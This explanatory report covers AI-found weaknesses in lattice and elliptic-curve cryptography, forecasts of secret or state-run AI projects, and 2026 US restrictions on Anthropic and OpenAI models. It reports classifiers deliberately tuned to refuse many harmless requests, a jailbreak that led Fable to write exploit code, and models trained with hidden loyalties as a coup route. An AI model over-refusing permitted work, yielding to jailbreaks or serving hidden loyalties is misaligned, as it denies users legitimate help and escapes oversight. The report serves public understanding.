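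A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key method with shorter keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, issued the first "post-quantum" replacements in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because it is very hard to find the grid point nearest to a given position. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes them efficient but may also help an attacker.

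On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results that unreleased Claude models had found. It had sent the material to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The US government had also seen drafts.

The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices. If *n* is the size of each component of the lattice and the number of components stays fixed, the running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This is much slower growth than cryptographers expected, so increasing *n* adds less security than they thought. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG estimated that even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup>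 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still infeasible. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

Rumours that the internet was broken had spread while the papers were private. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had an advance copy, asking why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". The complaint has some force, since the attack could not be carried out and two weeks of secrecy therefore protected no one. But Anthropic did give outsiders time to check a surprising claim, and then published the proofs.

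### The unpublished discoveries

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", *Feds* reported (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately.

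Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. He expected exploitation to remain a matter for national security agencies, out of criminals' reach. NIST (2026) said the same day that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged a faster transition. It did not name a weakened algorithm either.

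In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the finders. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

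Outside experts have tried to infer the rest, but their conclusions remain unconfirmed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their inferences. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspects from the list of methods the NSA wants removed that there is an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are not yet practical. The Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA still accepts RSA with long keys as a stopgap, which suggests no breakthrough in factoring. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move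 away from P-256.

The public record on who holds the results, as of 6 December, is short.

| Who | What is public |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Each found weaknesses and holds its own methods. They have not said whether they found the same ones. |
| NSA | Received the companies' reports. How much technical detail it has is not public. |
| The other two US agencies | Assessed the threat with the companies and the NSA. |
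| NCSC | Learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Its chief executive says it received a briefing, of unknown depth. |
| Other experts | Some know and have promised secrecy, as Soghoian understands it. |
| Other governments and laboratories | Nothing. |

### Withholding and disclosure

Someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the people who can fix it, keeps quiet for a limited time, often ninety days, and then publishes. Much of what happened in December fits this practice, known as responsible disclosure. The companies reported the weaknesses, and the officials told everyone to replace vulnerable methods. An agency that only wanted to keep reading other people's messages would have done better to say nothing. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption,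 so much of the repair is done.

The timing does not fit so well. Nobody has set a date for publication. No patch can repair a weakness in mathematics, so each system has to switch to another method, and people outside the circle have to plan that switch without knowing what is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC still gives other organisations until the end of 2030 for their highest-priority systems. The firms may only be cautious, but they know the details and are moving much faster than the British advice requires.

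Switching to a new standard also does not protect encrypted traffic that intelligence agencies have already recorded in the hope of reading it later. If the attack is affordable, whoever has it could keep reading old messages for decades. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA is reading them, or whether it knew of the weakness before the companies did.

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had pushed a flawed random-number generator into a NIST standard, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who had tried to cut the NSA out of the standards process, thinks AI will expose more such back doors. He is also suspicious about AI generally. Asked on 2 December about restricted chips reaching China, he said that company heads and the government were limiting access to hold on to power. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping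 It From You* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's not about keeping it from China. It's about keeping it from you." The encryption case supports him only in part, because the public lacks the details but has the warning and can already use the replacement, which NIST chose through an open process lasting years.

The same political website cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their cryptography research and leave any follow-up to small teams in close contact with the agency. If that is accurate, the government has gone beyond delaying publication and is trying to control who does the research. The companies did not mention such a request in their statement, but they did cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

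She is probably right. GCHQ's lead lasted a few years even though outsiders had only their own ingenuity, and this time two companies have separately found weaknesses in recent months. Rivals also now know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, much as other countries learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work, and they can read the NSA's list for hints about where to look. The US agencies expect AI with these abilities to reach criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

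So far, this is responsible disclosure with no end date, and the holders have a monopoly on the details until publication. Outsiders may find that monopoly harder to break than Diffie and Hellman did, because the companies are withholding the tool as well as the findings. They are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. CIRG had asked AI companies to do nearly the opposite and tell cryptographers what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics, and wants people from outside the security agencies to take part in those decisions.

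## Forecasts of a secret or state-run AI project

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 are secrets that resulted from testing AI models. A larger worry is that someone will keep the AI itself secret. Several people have forecast this since 2024, but they disagree about whether it would be a government, a company or a handful of insiders. Most of these forecasts rely on some form of the following argument.

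1. The most capable AI will give whoever controls it decisive power over everyone else.
2. Governments will notice this before the technology has spread.
3. They can seize the companies building it, or steer them closely enough.
4. The holders can keep the work secret and the finished model out of other hands.
5. They will gain more by keeping the AI than by selling or sharing it.

A state monopoly requires all five conditions. If, for illustration, each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. If governments fail to notice or to take control, the company that built the AI could still keep it to itself, provided the AI is decisive, easy to guard and worth keeping. On the same numbers, there is a further 18% chance of this. Doubting that Washington could run such a project is therefore a reason to worry less about a state monopoly, but not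 about a company keeping the AI.

### The main versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known forecast in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He expected superintelligence to follow quickly. He compared Washington's likely behaviour to early 2020, when officials played down Covid for weeks and Congress then spent trillions. A frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI companies, might prompt a similarly sudden response. The companies would then "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

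The project Aschenbrenner described would differ from the Manhattan Project in some ways. He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and noted that no earlier programme for weapons of mass destruction had relied so heavily on private companies. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and the Vice-President had known so little about the Manhattan Project. He also expected companies to sell civilian versions once the most dangerous period was over, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He was therefore forecasting that the monopoly on superintelligence would be temporary, except for military uses.

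As of December 2026, nobody has announced a merger or a secure site, though his dates have not yet passed. Officials did adopt the name. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, this was the first of 32 recommendations. The Commission wanted Congress to authorise multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon to give the work a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders first. It proposed to buy AGI from companies faster, and none of these measures required the government to own the companies or hide the work.

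The programme that followed was even more open. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and officials compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. In July 2026 the Energy Department announced 278 projects chosen from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Japan joined as the first foreign partner, according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, but it has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

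Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, worried more about secrecy inside a company. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argued that the first company to automate its own research might tell very few people and run its best models internally for months while the public used weaker ones. It might have respectable reasons, such as keeping the models from China, but a few busy and possibly biased people would then decide whether the AI was safe, with no outside experts to correct them. Secrecy would also give them enormous power. He wanted companies to publish enough about their systems for outsiders to check the work.

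Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), explained how such a group could use that power. Coups normally need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI that did their jobs would remove that check. The paper describes three routes to a coup. A head of government or company could deploy AI that openly obeys only one person. An insider could train hidden loyalties into models that other people then install in the army or civil service. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Only the third route needs a monopoly on the best AI, and hidden loyalties would work better if the company sold its model to everyone.

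### Fewer people who need to know

The Manhattan Project could keep most of its workers ignorant of its purpose, but not the scientists who designed the bomb. Two of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If AI did the research, a company or agency could employ far fewer scientists, so fewer people would be able to leak its secrets.

Sharing a secret with fewer people could make a leak much less likely. Suppose each person who knows it independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. With 500 people, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 99%. With 20, it is about 18%. The 1% figure is invented, and the members of a small group might be more loyal than a random sample, or more troubled by what they knew. Still, cutting the number of people from hundreds to dozens does more for secrecy than most vetting could.

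Replacing employees with AI also removes people who might object. Aschenbrenner wrote in a footnote that a chief executive with superintelligence might not need employees' cooperation to overthrow the government, because AI would already have replaced most of them. Ordinarily, researchers who dislike a project can resign or talk to a reporter, which hurts the company because it needs them.

Even a project with twenty researchers would need a huge data centre, with builders, electricity suppliers and chip deliveries. Foreign intelligence agencies could notice those and attack the computers without recruiting anybody. A small staff therefore protects the secret better from the public than from a rival state, the same imbalance that the Manhattan Project had.

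It is uncertain how near this is. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they were less sure how much that would speed up AI development as a whole.

### A weapon or an ingredient

States have rarely needed to own the technologies they depend on. Every tank and missile relies on electricity and steel, and private companies produce most of both. A government can buy jet engines from a company that also supplies airlines and keep only the bomber's design secret. If AI is also an input that becomes useful only when combined with particular data and equipment, governments can protect the final product and leave the rest of the industry alone.

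Nuclear weapons were unusual because the government controlled so much of the process, from fuel to finished bomb. AI would resemble them if a model could produce something decisive almost by itself. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 are some evidence that it can. But the government learned of them without owning the companies, so they don't show that a state must own the AI to benefit from it.

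The comparison with electricity looks weakest for research. Power stations do not design better power stations, but an AI that designs its successor might give its owner a growing lead. A government that waited to buy the result might find that nobody would sell it.

### Noticing and taking control

American officials have noticed the AI race. Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling it "Manhattan Project 2" by February 2025, according to War on the Rocks. But officials may not know how far companies have automated their own research, and Fist and colleagues want companies to show this more clearly to both the government and the public. If officials learn about a breakthrough only when a product appears, they may learn of it many months late.

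Seizing AI companies outright would be difficult. Alphabet and Microsoft build AI alongside search engines and office software, and no government could easily take the AI business and leave the rest working. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are together worth almost $4 trillion, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Their investors would go to court, and politicians who credit private competition for America's lead would hesitate to end that competition.

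Under a rival forecast, known as soft nationalisation, governments will gradually gain control of AI companies without needing to seize them. The mildest measures are contracts and reporting rules. Officials could later place permanent inspectors inside companies, decide who they may sell to, require permission for large training runs or take seats on the board. At some point the difference between a heavily regulated company and a state-owned one becomes hard to define, and full ownership remains a last resort.

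Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that this has already begun. He counts equity stakes, export controls, national-security vetoes and dependence on government contracts as forms of nationalisation. The US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Trump said in June 2026 that public stakes in AI companies could become "a partnership with the American public" (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). Kalash's definition is so broad that banking and aviation would also count as partly nationalised. But events since 2024, including the orders and disputes of 2026, fit gradual control much better than a sudden merger.

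Gradual state control need not produce a monopoly. A government that owns shares in an AI company makes money when the company sells more, so it has a reason to favour wide release. Inspection and licensing also involve many people, and courts can review many of the decisions. The danger would be a government that could choose the company's customers without the public being able to see who they were.

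### Keeping the weights

Secrecy about a project is of little use if a spy copies the weights. Even a file of several terabytes is easy to copy for anyone with unrestricted access, according to Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

A report from the research institute RAND defines five levels of security. The lowest stops amateur hackers, and the highest is meant to stop the world's best espionage organisations, which can have more than a thousand staff and spend years on one target. Such an organisation could recruit the target's employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or infer what the computers in a building are doing from its power use and radio emissions. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, thinks a Manhattan Project for AI would need the highest level. That would require sealed buildings, computers with no outside connection, a check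 of every component's origin, and defences that nobody has yet invented.

Staffing would be another problem. By some measures, almost half of the best AI researchers come from China, and many might fail or refuse background checks. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, doubted that top engineers would move to rural North Dakota when they could join a startup. Nevo answered that only small groups need direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so most employees could live normally. Automated research would shrink those groups further.

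Releasing a model makes it harder to protect, so a model is easiest to guard when no customer can use it. Rivals can train a smaller model to imitate a released model's answers, a method called distillation. Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model using only queries. Nevo knew of no reliable way to rule out such extraction from a model connected to the internet.

The risk that the model is stolen is a strong objection to forecasts of a lasting American monopoly, but a weaker one to forecasts of control by a few, because a thief would have the same reasons to keep the model secret. If two governments had superintelligence, everyone else would still be without it. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief could also use it to develop more advanced AI.

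### Selling or keeping

The commercial objection is that AI companies make money by giving access to as many people as possible. Gibbons used this argument in War on the Rocks in September 2026, when she examined the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear states lock their weapons away and try to prevent any unauthorised use, whereas AI companies want rapid, widespread use. She regarded steps such as Anthropic's limited early release of Claude Mythos 5 as modest exceptions. On this account, the comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading because it focuses attention on a hidden weapon and a race to build it, while much of the danger she described comes from products that ill-intentioned people can already buy. She wanted to give the US government time to deal with such threats.

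She is right about the present industry, but a company can sell one model and use the income to fund a better one that it keeps to itself. The need for revenue therefore limits how long a company can hold back a model, but doesn't stop it from doing so.

A delay in releasing models matters more when progress is faster. Fist and colleagues say AI's capabilities in software development double about every seven months. At that rate, a company that releases its models seven months late has an internal model twice as capable as the public one, by that measure. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same delay would produce a 128-fold gap, even if the company became no more secretive. Faster progress of this kind is the most plausible way for a few insiders to end up with a monopoly, because nobody has to plan it.

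A government has different incentives because it can fund a project from taxes without selling anything. But it would also want the economic growth that wide use could bring. Aschenbrenner expected it to share peaceful benefits with countries that agreed not to build their own superintelligence, much as nuclear states offered civilian reactors. This arrangement would let other countries use the products while the government kept the technology.

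### Who ought to control it

Aschenbrenner called his forecast mainly descriptive, but he also defended it. He thought a random chief executive should not command something like a nuclear arsenal, and he trusted courts, elections and the habits of military officers more than the special boards AI companies had created. Gibbons agreed that the executives lack a democratic mandate. An American president answers to voters and can be impeached by Congress, while an executive answers mostly to investors. She proposed binding oversight of every company.

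The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go much further and nationalise the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he observed that some of the people building AI put the chance that it kills everyone above 10%. Outsiders cannot tell whether these people are sincere or making a sales pitch before their companies sell shares to the public, and he thought either possibility was a reason to take the technology from its owners. Some readers assumed he meant a bailout, since France had paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners should get nothing. He called nationalisation a question of sovereignty and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

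Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a less drastic version in June 2026. According to Daily Maverick, large AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, have voting rights and board seats, and pay dividends to citizens. This would spread the profits widely, but who held the power would depend on who appointed the fund's managers.

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes all of this. He argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that partial stakes have the same flaw as outright ownership, because officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and nobody knows that in advance. In a competitive market, companies find out by trying different approaches, some of which fail. He also fears for free speech, because AI is a communications technology,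 and would rather use broad taxes and general regulation. His case is strong if AI is a general input like electricity, but much weaker if one company could soon gain decisive power, since competition would then produce a winner that no later competitor could challenge.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at the start of March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He was answering questions online just after OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and the government had moved against Anthropic for refusing similar terms. He was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, and also of a government that approved mass surveillance of its own people. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI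 deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". The journalist Kevin Roose wondered whether the dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation, according to Futurism.

Altman had a commercial interest in defending his contract, but the two fears are compatible. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worried about presidents as well as company executives. They wanted AI in government to obey the law rather than a person, independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems. A state-owned company without those safeguards could be more dangerous than a private one, because the person in charge of the AI would already command the army.

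### What would tell the forecasts apart

The forecasts predict different events, and some of these would be visible from outside.

| Observation | Forecast it would support |
|---|---|
| Leading companies merge their research under a government contract, and senior researchers move to a closed site | Aschenbrenner's Project |
| Officials approve training runs, choose customers or join boards, while the companies go on competing | Soft nationalisation |
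| Released models fall further behind the ones a company uses internally, and fewer employees know what the internal ones can do | Kokotajlo's secret training |
| A company or agency stops outsiders from checking whose orders its models obey | The conditions for an AI-enabled coup |
| Rivals and open-weight models match each new capability within months | No lasting monopoly |

A merger of the largest companies would be almost impossible to hide, but secret training would be much harder to detect. Flyorov could notice that the physics journals had gone silent, whereas an AI company could keep releasing products every few weeks while it held back its best model. To detect this, outsiders would need the company to report what its internal models can do and how much of its computing power goes to its own research rather than to its customers. Employees would also need legal protection if they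 disclosed that those reports were false.

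## How the US government restricted AI models in 2026

During 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from military suppliers, ordered it to keep its best models from foreigners, and asked its rival OpenAI to delay a release. These actions are the best evidence so far of what officials do when a private company holds AI that they think matters to national security, although none of them was nationalisation and most happened in public.

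### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for ordinary customers, and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human in control.

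In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet run such weapons reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

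On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop the government and its contractors from working with it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since a company the armed forces cannot do without should not also be labeled a danger to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

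At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for those that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and forbade anyone doing business with the military from dealing commercially with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had just described Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable security threat, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

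The Pentagon had relied on two different laws for the label, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August, though the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere. The law in her case was written to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems, and it did not authorise Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. Lin found that he and Trump were punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had it.

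The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, refused in April to suspend the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version after delivery. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic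 trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the government can still use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

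Hegseth wanted unrestricted, but not exclusive, use of Claude. He did not ask Anthropic to stop selling to anyone else, at least until he tried to ruin its business with contractors. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and within days OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Competition between the companies made it easier for the government to get its way. If one company had been far ahead, Hegseth could not have gone elsewhere, and he would have had more reason to carry out the other threat, which was to compel the company to comply.

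### Mythos by invitation

While the lawsuits continued, Anthropic chose to restrict a new model of its own, Claude Mythos Preview, because it thought the model was too good at hacking for general release. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

Government agencies were among the early users of Mythos, despite Trump's promise never to do business with Anthropic again. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company had access to it. The NSA and NASA were deploying the model by about mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cited. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on it. Lin thought these dealings were hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

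The website Claw Times, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the White House opposed giving Mythos to more organisations, partly because extra demand might interfere with the government's own use. It also mentions the security risk, which Anthropic itself had given as its reason for limiting access. If true, the concern about demand is the clearest sign in 2026 of officials wanting to limit others' access for the government's benefit. But the account is third-hand, and a shortage of computing power is a more ordinary motive than a wish for lasting control.

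The wider public waited nine weeks, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to partners who already had the preview (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The two releases share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

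### A voluntary system

A week before Fable came out, Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models. He had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order might hurt American competitiveness. By the time he signed it, the proposed review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

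The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for AI companies. The NSA would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". A company could then give the government such a model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. It could also work with officials to choose those partners, who would get the model before everyone else.

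This would give the government access to new models before anyone else. But the same order told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, which someone planning a monopoly would not do. Trump also specified that the section on new models did not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing them, but ten days later his Commerce Department demanded a licence under a different law.

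### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. According to National Law Review, this was the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model. They had long applied to goods and, in the 1990s, to encryption software.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring any Mythos or Fable model to another country, or to any foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States shares controlled technology with a foreigner there. A French engineer at Anthropic's offices would have needed a licence to use the model she worked on. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal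 penalties and set no end date.

He cited two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown examined on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

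Both grounds required a very broad reading of the rules. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. Fable's users sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, without receiving a copy of the model, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department had said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. The regulation about military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick's order also covered people from other countries, including Canadians and Germans.

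Americans lost access to the models too, although the order did not forbid them to use them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night because that was the only sure way to exclude foreigners. Older Claude models stayed available. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

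### Why the government acted

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic pieced together the reason from conversations and gave its version in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and issued the order.

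David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, gave an account less flattering to Anthropic. According to AI Catalog's summary of a Tom's Hardware article, he claimed that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that a Chinese group had gained access to Fable, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. An urgent order makes more sense if a Chinese group was using the jailbreak, but Anthropic mentions no such group in either of its public accounts.

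Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave people nothing new. It found that older and weaker models, including the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could write the same attack code. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that nobody could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear and fair procedures.

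These tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a great deal of money at stake, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. The government offered nothing that specific in public. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, raised much the same problem in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, whether officials had tested them by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order withdrawn.

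Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also caused harmless coding requests to be refused more often. The fix took less than three weeks, so Sacks was right that Anthropic could do something about the flaw, but that doesn't mean the flaw was serious enough to justify turning off the model.

### How the order ended

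On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure therefore regained access to the model, which had fewer safeguards than Fable, while ordinary customers still could not use Fable. This had some logic, because the government had lost confidence in Fable's safeguards, and safeguards matter less when the users are few and known. For the next few days, access depended almost entirely on whether officials trusted the user.

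Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. By its own account, Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks promptly, assign staff to joint research, and provide computing power for the government's tests. It described some of this as a continuation of existing work. Still, Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse, because it had just lost its main product for over two weeks and had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

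### OpenAI's staged release

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to the model.

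OpenAI said it had "shared" these companies' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. Commerce Department experts then tested the model, the White House cleared it, and OpenAI set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026), a delay of 13 days.

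OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and legally it was, but it agreed two weeks after Lutnick had shown that he could act against a company without its agreement. A voluntary system backed by that example may be stricter in practice than its written terms, and harder to challenge, because a court has no order to review.

### Public stakes

The other way the US government might gain influence over AI companies is by taking equity stakes, such as the 5% of OpenAI already mentioned. India's government may also take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which it has helped with public funding and computing. A stake of that size brings in money but little control, and would not let either government keep a model for itself.

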